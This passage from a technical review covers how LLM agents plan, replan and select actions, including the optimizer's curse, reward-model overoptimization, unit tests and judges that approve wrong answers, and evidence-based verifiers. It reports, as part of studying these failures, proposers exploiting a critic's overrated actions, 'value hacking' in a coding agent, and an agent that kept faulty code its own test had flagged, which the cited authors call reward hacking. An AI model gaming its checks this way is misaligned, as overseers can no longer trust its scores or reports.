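In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) had the 2024 model Llama-3.3-70B write a new plan at every step, at longer fixed intervals or never. The model played Crafter, a survival game, and searched for a target in a partly visible graph. In both tasks, it did best with an intermediate interval. In the graph task, the agent that planned at every step retraced its path most often, which suggests that its new plans often conflicted with earlier ones. The same pattern appeared with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in TextWorld, though the exact curves differed.

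According to Paglieri and colleagues, an agent should write a new plan $p_t$ only if the expected improvement over the old one,

$$A_{\text{plan}}=\mathbb{E}\left[V(c_t,p_t)-V(c_t,p_{t-1})\right],$$

exceeds the cost of planning. Here $c_t$ is everything the agent has in its context. The cost includes tokens, time and the instability that comes from frequent changes of plan. Prompts alone did not teach the model to make this decision. When told to plan only if necessary, it tended to plan at every step or not at all.

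Training the smaller Llama-3.1-8B worked better. It first imitated 1,024 games in which the 70B model had planned at various intervals, then learned by reinforcement learning with a penalty for the length of its plans. It scored 0.387 in Crafter, compared with 0.379 for the untrained 70B model, and generated 85 per cent fewer tokens. Without the imitation stage, reinforcement learning produced a worse agent when the model could write plans than when it couldn't.

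Otani and colleagues tested newer models on a more extreme alternative, in which the agent writes out all its tool calls in advance and replans only when one fails. They compared this with planning one call at a time on questions about databases and Wikipedia. In 17 of 20 comparisons, the two methods scored within four percentage points of each other. Gemini 3 Flash scored 15 and 17 points higher with full plans on two database benchmarks, while Qwen3-235B scored ten points higher with single steps on the Wikipedia questions. Planning one call at a time used 1.3 to 4.7 times as many input tokens.

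These tasks are unusually forgiving because the agents only look up information, the data stays the same while they work, and a bad call usually returns an error or an empty result. In the hotel task, however, opening the booking page succeeds, so an agent that replans only after failures would press the cancel button without replanning and pay the fee.

Agents have more reason to replan on websites, because a plan written in advance relies on guesses about pages the agent hasn't seen. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) found that agents completed more of their subgoals after one round of replanning based on what they had seen of the site. The new plans resembled human plans less than the original plans did, so similarity to a human plan was a poor predictor of whether a plan would work.

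*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) describes an approach between full plans and single steps. The agent plans only as far as its observations support. In the hotel task, the first plan would end once the booking page opens, because the agent hasn't yet seen the cancellation terms.

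## When the planner exploits its critic's errors

Replanning corrects an agent's wrong predictions once the real page appears, but the same critic scores the new candidates. If the critic overrates certain actions, the agent could pick one of them at every new step. Choosing the highest-scoring action makes this worse, because an action can score highest by being good or by being greatly overrated.

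### The optimizer's curse

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one tends to be too high. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates then averages 0.85, so a decision maker who trusts it will be disappointed by that amount on average.

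The same happens to a judge that scores equally good candidates from 0 to 1. If their true value is $V$ and the judge's error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{top score}]-V=\sigma\,m_N,$$

where $m_N$ is the average of the largest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.42 for eight. With $\sigma=0.1$, the top score is therefore about 0.10 too high with four candidates and 0.14 too high with eight.

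If the candidates are equal, it doesn't matter which one the agent picks. But the inflated score does harm when a program compares it with a threshold, as Koh's tree search does to decide whether to stop. With more candidates, the top score passes the threshold more often even if no page is any better.

The curse weakens when one option is clearly best, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler reported in 2006. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixes an error in their simulation. When the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, and the analyst picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. At two standard deviations, the expected disappointment is 0.21, not 0.05, and the analyst picks the best option 92 per cent of the time.

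A threshold can inflate the scores of accepted actions even when there is only one candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses systems that propose changes to themselves and keep those measured as improvements. If an action lowers the chance of success by 0.1 and the critic's error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the action looks like an improvement 16 per cent of the time, and the critic then overrates it by an average of 0.15. A gate like Zou's, which accepts an action if its score is high enough, can accept overrated actions in the same way.

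### How a better action loses

Overestimates lead to bad choices when the critic is less accurate for some candidates than others. Suppose one candidate has a true value of 0.7 and the critic scores it exactly right. The others are worth only 0.5, but their scores have an error of 0.2 because they are unfamiliar to the critic.

| Candidates worth 0.5 | Their average top score | Chance that the better action loses | Average true value of the chosen action |
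|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 16% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 40% | 0.62 |
| 7 | 0.77 | 70% | 0.56 |
| 15 | 0.85 | 93% | 0.51 |

With seven such rivals, the highest-scoring one averages 0.77 and usually beats the action worth 0.7. Each added candidate makes the agent's choice worse, even though the good action is always on the list.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which pulls each score towards the value the analyst expected beforehand. If true values usually have a mean of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\tau$, the corrected score is

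$$\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\text{score}-\mu).$$

With $\mu=0.5$ and $\tau=0.1$, a noisy score of 0.77 falls to 0.55 while the exact score of 0.7 is unchanged, so the agent picks the better action. The correction needs an error estimate for each candidate, which an off-the-shelf judge doesn't supply. If every candidate has the same error, the correction makes the top score less inflated but doesn't change the order of the candidates.

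### Learned simulators and reward models

Planners that use learned simulators face the same problem, which Jiang described as a form of overfitting. PETS, a robot planner that Chua and colleagues presented in 2018, used an ensemble of probabilistic dynamics models. If an action sequence looks good in only one model, averaging the models' predictions removes most of its false advantage, but this works only if the models make different mistakes.

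Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as selection gets stronger. Their critics were reward models, which predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. Human judgements are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people and defined the true score. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its preferences, generated $n$ answers to each prompt and picked the one that the smaller model scored highest. As $n$ grew, the true score rose and later fell. It followed the curve

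$$R=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}}.$$

Here $R$ is the gain in true score over an unselected answer, and $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far selection moves the output away from the model's usual answers. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast selection helps at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the critic's errors eventually lower the score. $R$ peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$.

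With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the best number of candidates is about 150. For a worse critic with $\beta=0.5$, the best number is about six, and the whole gain has disappeared by 150. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed smoothly with the size of the critic, and training critics on more data led to higher true scores and less overoptimisation.

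*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a newer law for critics trained on limited preference data. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard and critics of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the law explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. It held for best-of-N and for another way of optimising against the critic.

Both studies concern single answers. An agent that picks from eight candidates at each of 40 steps could move much further from its usual behaviour, because the KL divergence adds up over the run and can reach 48, compared with 10 for a single choice among 60,000 answers. Gao and colleagues advise against using this measure to compare different kinds of optimisation, so their curve can't predict where the agent's success would peak. But repeated selection may help explain the value hacking in Zainullina's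 coding agent, where the critic's scores rose even for attempts that later failed.

### Checks that pass wrong answers

A coding agent can use unit tests as its selector and keep generating solutions until one passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that having tests that sometimes pass wrong solutions limits the accuracy this method can reach.

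Suppose the tests pass every correct solution and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. If a model solves a problem 60 per cent of the time, 94 per cent of its passing solutions are correct. If a weaker model solves it 10 per cent of the time, only 53 per cent are. Generating more solutions makes it more likely that one will pass, but doesn't make a passing solution more likely to be correct. The weaker model therefore can't match the stronger model's 60 per cent success rate on a single attempt, however many solutions it generates.

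This pattern appeared on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The original tests served as the selector, and a larger set of hidden tests checked which solutions were correct. Weaker models produced more wrong solutions that passed the original tests, and several could not have matched GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

They then counted each correct solution as a benefit of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that passed. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because problems that take many attempts tend to be harder, and a solution that passes is more likely to be wrong. When the penalty was greater than 1, the best number could be zero. In the example above, with a penalty of 2, each solution accepted from the weaker model loses 0.42 on average.

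These were older models, and people had written the tests. But the ceiling applies to any selector that approves some wrong answers, including a judge that an agent keeps consulting until the judge approves an action. A wrong action that the agent can't undo is like a wrong answer with a high penalty.

### What misleads judges of agents

Some of a judge's errors follow a pattern. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that judges respond to how a run is presented and favour outputs from their own family of models. Bhandari's judges, for example, preferred longer responses. With such a judge, a proposer that writes long, confident actions could score higher without being right more often.

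A judge can also seem accurate but select poorly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), Landesberg had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 chat prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, which many developers would accept, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest out of four achieved 21 per cent of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

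Most of the agreement came from differences between prompts, since some prompts get better answers than others whichever answer is picked. The equivalent for an agent is a critic that recognises easy tasks but can't rank the actions available on one page. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs were ties. It captured 61 per cent of the possible improvement when it compared two answers directly, but only 21 per cent when it scored the answers in the same pairs separately. The test included 500 easy pairs, which raised the results, and chat answers may be easier to compare than actions.

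Research agents show a similar weakness. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), judges were less accurate at picking the one verified run from among four to seven flawed alternatives than at comparing it with a single alternative. Accuracy dropped most when they compared long records of how the agents had worked. Part of the drop is unavoidable, because a judge that has an independent 80 per cent chance of getting each comparison right would rank the verified run above five alternatives only 33 per cent of the time.

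Scores for terminal agents can also be close together. Sun and colleagues examined LLM-as-a-Verifier, a system that scores runs from their transcripts, on 36 tasks where some runs had passed and others had failed. Of 180 scores, 139 fell between 0.45 and 0.55. In 14 of the tasks, the top two scores were less than 0.02 apart, so a small error could change which run won.

Sampling more candidates can lower success, but it doesn't always. Seer's 35-billion-parameter agent did worse with 32 candidates than with eight, but this was a single comparison on one benchmark.

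### Invented states

Wrong predictions can produce wrong scores too. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) gives the example of an agent that predicts its action has opened a door when the door is still closed. If the agent doesn't check, it plans to walk through. When that fails, it may keep reasoning as if the door were open.

Choosing the highest-scoring candidate favours errors that make a plan look better than it is. If a door is wrongly predicted to be open, a plan that depends on it can rank first, whereas wrongly predicting that the door is locked only removes a plan. WebDreamer's predicted link to hard disks, on a page of paper and pens, had the same effect as the door wrongly predicted to be open.

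Song and Cai studied tasks made up of linked steps, each of which is pending, active, completed, failed or skipped. In their large-scale tests, an agent that replanned as it went invented a state or chose an invalid action in 24 per cent of decisions at the first step and 39 per cent at the tenth. Their system, Hybrid-WM, adds a small neural network trained on real transitions. When the network's prediction differs strongly from the language model's, the language model has to revise its prediction or its action before going ahead. Hybrid-WM reduced the error rate to 12 per cent at the first step and 16 per cent at the tenth, and raised the success rate from 67 to 84 per cent.

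Those figures come from a program that imitates GPT-4o-mini. In live tests on the same four kinds of task, the real GPT-4o-mini completed every task with or without Hybrid-WM. With Hybrid-WM, its share of wrong predicted states fell from 17.6 to 3.5 per cent, and it used about 20 per cent more tokens. In another live test, which involved following links between facts, the agent without the extra network got 89 per cent of its predicted states wrong but still succeeded 83 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent with the network. Many of the wrong predictions evidently did no harm, which is another case of the objective mismatch that Lambert described.

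The small network catches an error only if its prediction differs from the other model's. If both models wrongly predict that the door will open, the agent goes ahead.

### Chance errors and learned exploits

Whether extra candidates waste effort or do damage depends on the kind of error. Gao and colleagues consider a critic whose score $\hat X$ is the true value $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both are normally distributed, the expected true value of an answer with score $\hat x$ is

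$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid\hat X=\hat x]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(\hat x-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

The fraction is never negative, so a higher score still means a better answer on average. Noise of this kind inflates the winning answer's score, but sampling more candidates doesn't make the result worse.

Success falls only if something else goes wrong. The noise may be larger for some candidates, as in the example with seven unfamiliar actions. Or selection may find answers unlike those in the critic's training data. If longer answers were always better in training, the critic may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where extra length helps. Gao and colleagues think errors on unfamiliar answers caused most of the decline in their experiments.

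Training against the critic can also teach a proposer to repeat actions that the critic consistently overrates, because reinforcement learning makes every highly scored action more likely next time. A fixed proposer produces such actions only by chance. Bhandari's judges did not make cheating more common, but the proposers had not been trained to score well with them.

In Gao's comparison, training with reinforcement learning reached a higher peak true score than best-of-N, although it initially opened a larger gap between the critic's score and the true score. The researchers add that their models were too weak to manipulate a critic actively, and that the results may not hold for models that can.

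A developer can get some idea of the cause by having the judge score each chosen action again. If the first score was high by chance, the new score will be lower on average. In that case, averaging several scores helps, as it did when Koh's judge rated each page 20 times. If the score stays high but the action fails, the judge has a consistent bias, and more ratings from the same judge won't remove it.

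Retraining the critic on what the proposer now produces can correct such a bias. For reinforcement learning with $k$ rounds of fresh labels, Gao and colleagues estimate that the final true score rises by $\beta d\ln k$, where $\beta$ is the constant from their curve for that method. They did not test the simplifying assumptions behind this estimate. By this formula, going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four, and each round needs new judgements from people or new results from the environment. Retraining would not reduce the part of the gap caused by random noise.

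### Fewer candidates

The remedy that takes the least computation is to generate fewer candidates, but the agent may then never see a good action. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested models that control robot arms. The models succeeded 33 per cent of the time with one attempt, and at least once 92 per cent of the time with 32 attempts. A good selector could achieve much of that improvement.

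Xie's system kept improving as the number of candidates rose to 32. With Qwen3.5-9B on household tasks, it reached 51.1 per cent with four candidates and 53.6 per cent with eight. The improvement may have continued because the critic was trained on both successful and failed actions from a similar proposer, which resembled the candidates it would have to rank. The right number of candidates therefore depends on the critic, and developers have to find it by measuring real success. They can't use the critic's average score, because it rises with every added candidate.

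### Language probability and learned value

A selector can also draw on the proposer's own opinion. SayCan, a robot system from 2022, is an early example. A language model estimates how likely each skill, such as "pick up the sponge", is to be a useful next step. A learned value function, which Xie and colleagues call an affordance function, estimates whether the robot can carry it out from where it is. The robot executes the skill with the highest product,

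$$p(\text{skill}\mid\text{instruction})\times p(\text{success}\mid\text{state},\text{skill}).$$

If someone spills a drink, the language model may give a high score to using a vacuum cleaner. If there is none in the room, the value estimate for that action is close to zero, and so is the product of the two scores. An error in one estimate matters less when the other is low.

Multiplying the two estimates fails when both are high for a bad action. In the hotel example, pressing "Cancel booking" sounds like the right step and is almost certain to work, but it would cost the user 40 euros. Neither estimate measures the side effects of a skill that succeeds.

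Xie's system, SVA, also combines a critic with the proposer's probability, and it adds a penalty for uncertainty. It picks the candidate with the highest value of

$$\mu(s,a)-\lambda_1\,\sigma(s,a)+\lambda_2\ln p(a\mid s).$$

The critic has five output heads that each estimate the action's value. Their average is $\mu$ and their standard deviation is $\sigma$, so disagreement between the heads lowers the score. For high-level plans, $p$ is the proportion of the proposer's samples that contained the plan. The last term favours plans that the proposer often suggests, so a rare plan needs a higher value to get the same score.

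In one household task, the instruction mentioned an apple on the sofa but asked the robot to find a plate and move it to a brown table. The proposer sampled going to the sofa 44 per cent of the time and the plate plan only 6 per cent. The critic scored the sofa plan at −0.13 and the plate plan at 0.29. With $\lambda_2=0.1$, the setting for these tasks, the last term reduces the plate plan's lead from 0.42 to 0.23. Ignoring disagreement, any $\lambda_2$ above about 0.22 would have sent the robot to the sofa. The term that protects against strange actions with inflated scores also penalizes good plans that the proposer rarely samples.

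SVA raised success on a real two-armed robot from 107 of 250 trials to 139, which is more than the margin of error. To find out why it worked, the researchers removed parts of the system in a simulated navigation test with Qwen3.5-9B:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full system | 56.1% |
| Critic trained without tree search | 50.8% |
| Majority vote instead of a critic | 43.3% |
| One candidate | 39.2% |

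Each rate comes from 360 episodes, so the margin of error on the difference between two rates is about seven points. The critic clearly helped, but the benefit of training it on tree search is less certain. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the penalty or the proposer's probability, so the gains can't be credited to either. In one set of robot tests, $\lambda_2$ was zero.

A disagreement penalty would solve the earlier example if the heads disagreed by as much as they were wrong. The best of the seven unfamiliar actions scores 0.77 with an error of 0.2, so a $\lambda_1$ above 0.35 would usually put it below the action worth 0.7. But the heads can share a mistake, and their disagreement doesn't measure it. If each head has an error of 0.2 and half of the variance comes from a shared mistake, averaging five heads reduces the error only to 0.15, compared with 0.09 if their mistakes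 were independent.

SVA's heads probably share many mistakes, because they use the same small language model and learned from the same targets. Separate critics with different training data would be more independent, but each would require more compute for training and scoring. SVA's scoring is fast. Increasing the number of candidates from one to 64 raised the time for a robot decision from 0.12 to 0.34 seconds. Collecting the training data is more demanding, because it requires a simulator that can return to earlier states and recognise success.

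### Scores that need evidence

Penalties adjust a score without checking the facts behind it. Sun's Agent-as-a-Verifier replaces the score with a certificate that lists what the system checked and what it found. It usually examines finished runs, in these steps:

1. A language model lists the claims in the run, such as "the output file contains the fifth-ranked document".
2. Another model turns the task's instructions into required checks. It doesn't see the run, so the agent can't narrow the task to what it happened to do.
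3. Further models propose a way to carry out each check, run it on the files that the agent left behind, and review the result.
4. An ordinary program combines the results into a verdict, from "verified" down to "refuted". A check that crashes never counts in the run's favour, and the agent's own record can't prove a claim about the final files.

The team tested it on five recorded runs of each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. It chose a passing run for 80 tasks, compared with 74 for LLM-as-a-Verifier using the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. A perfect selector would have reached 86. The six-task lead would be statistically significant at the usual level only if LLM-as-a-Verifier never did better on any task. The scoring rule may also have helped it. A task counted as solved if any of the runs tied for first place had passed, and a short list of verdicts produces more ties than fine-grained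 scores.

The system can also check an agent's claims while it works and send back counterexamples. This raised the number of completed tasks from 63 to 73 of 87 on Terminal-Bench, from 37 to 45 of 50 in a test of finding software vulnerabilities, and from 8 to 11 of 12 on FrontierMath's public problems. Across all three, 30 tasks succeeded only with the verifier and nine only without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But runs took about ten times as long with the verifier, and the plain agent did not get the same amount of computation to check its own work.

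In one case, the verifier found a fault in a program that had passed the benchmark. The program had to find the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix and its eigenvector. After trying 4,083 matrices, the verifier found one with entries around $10^{23}$ for which the answer broke the condition stated in the task. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking. That is a strong term for a rounding error on extreme inputs, although the agent kept the code after its own later test had shown a similar failure.

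Checking a result against evidence doesn't help if the agent produced that evidence. In two of the six tasks where the system missed a passing run, it approved a failing one after comparing the result with the agent's own data. In two others, it rejected the only passing run because it read an instruction too literally, and in the last two it could not run the decisive check. A stronger verifier model, GPT-5.6 Terra, corrected some errors of this sort in a follow-up test. But both models approved a faulty database repair after checking it against the agent's own repaired database.

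Checking a finished run also takes tens of minutes, while producing it took about three. That is too slow to do before every click, but an agent could apply a simpler version of the rule before an action it can't undo. If the judge had to point to a line on the booking page offering free cancellation, it would not find one, and that would be a reason to stop before pressing the 40-euro button.
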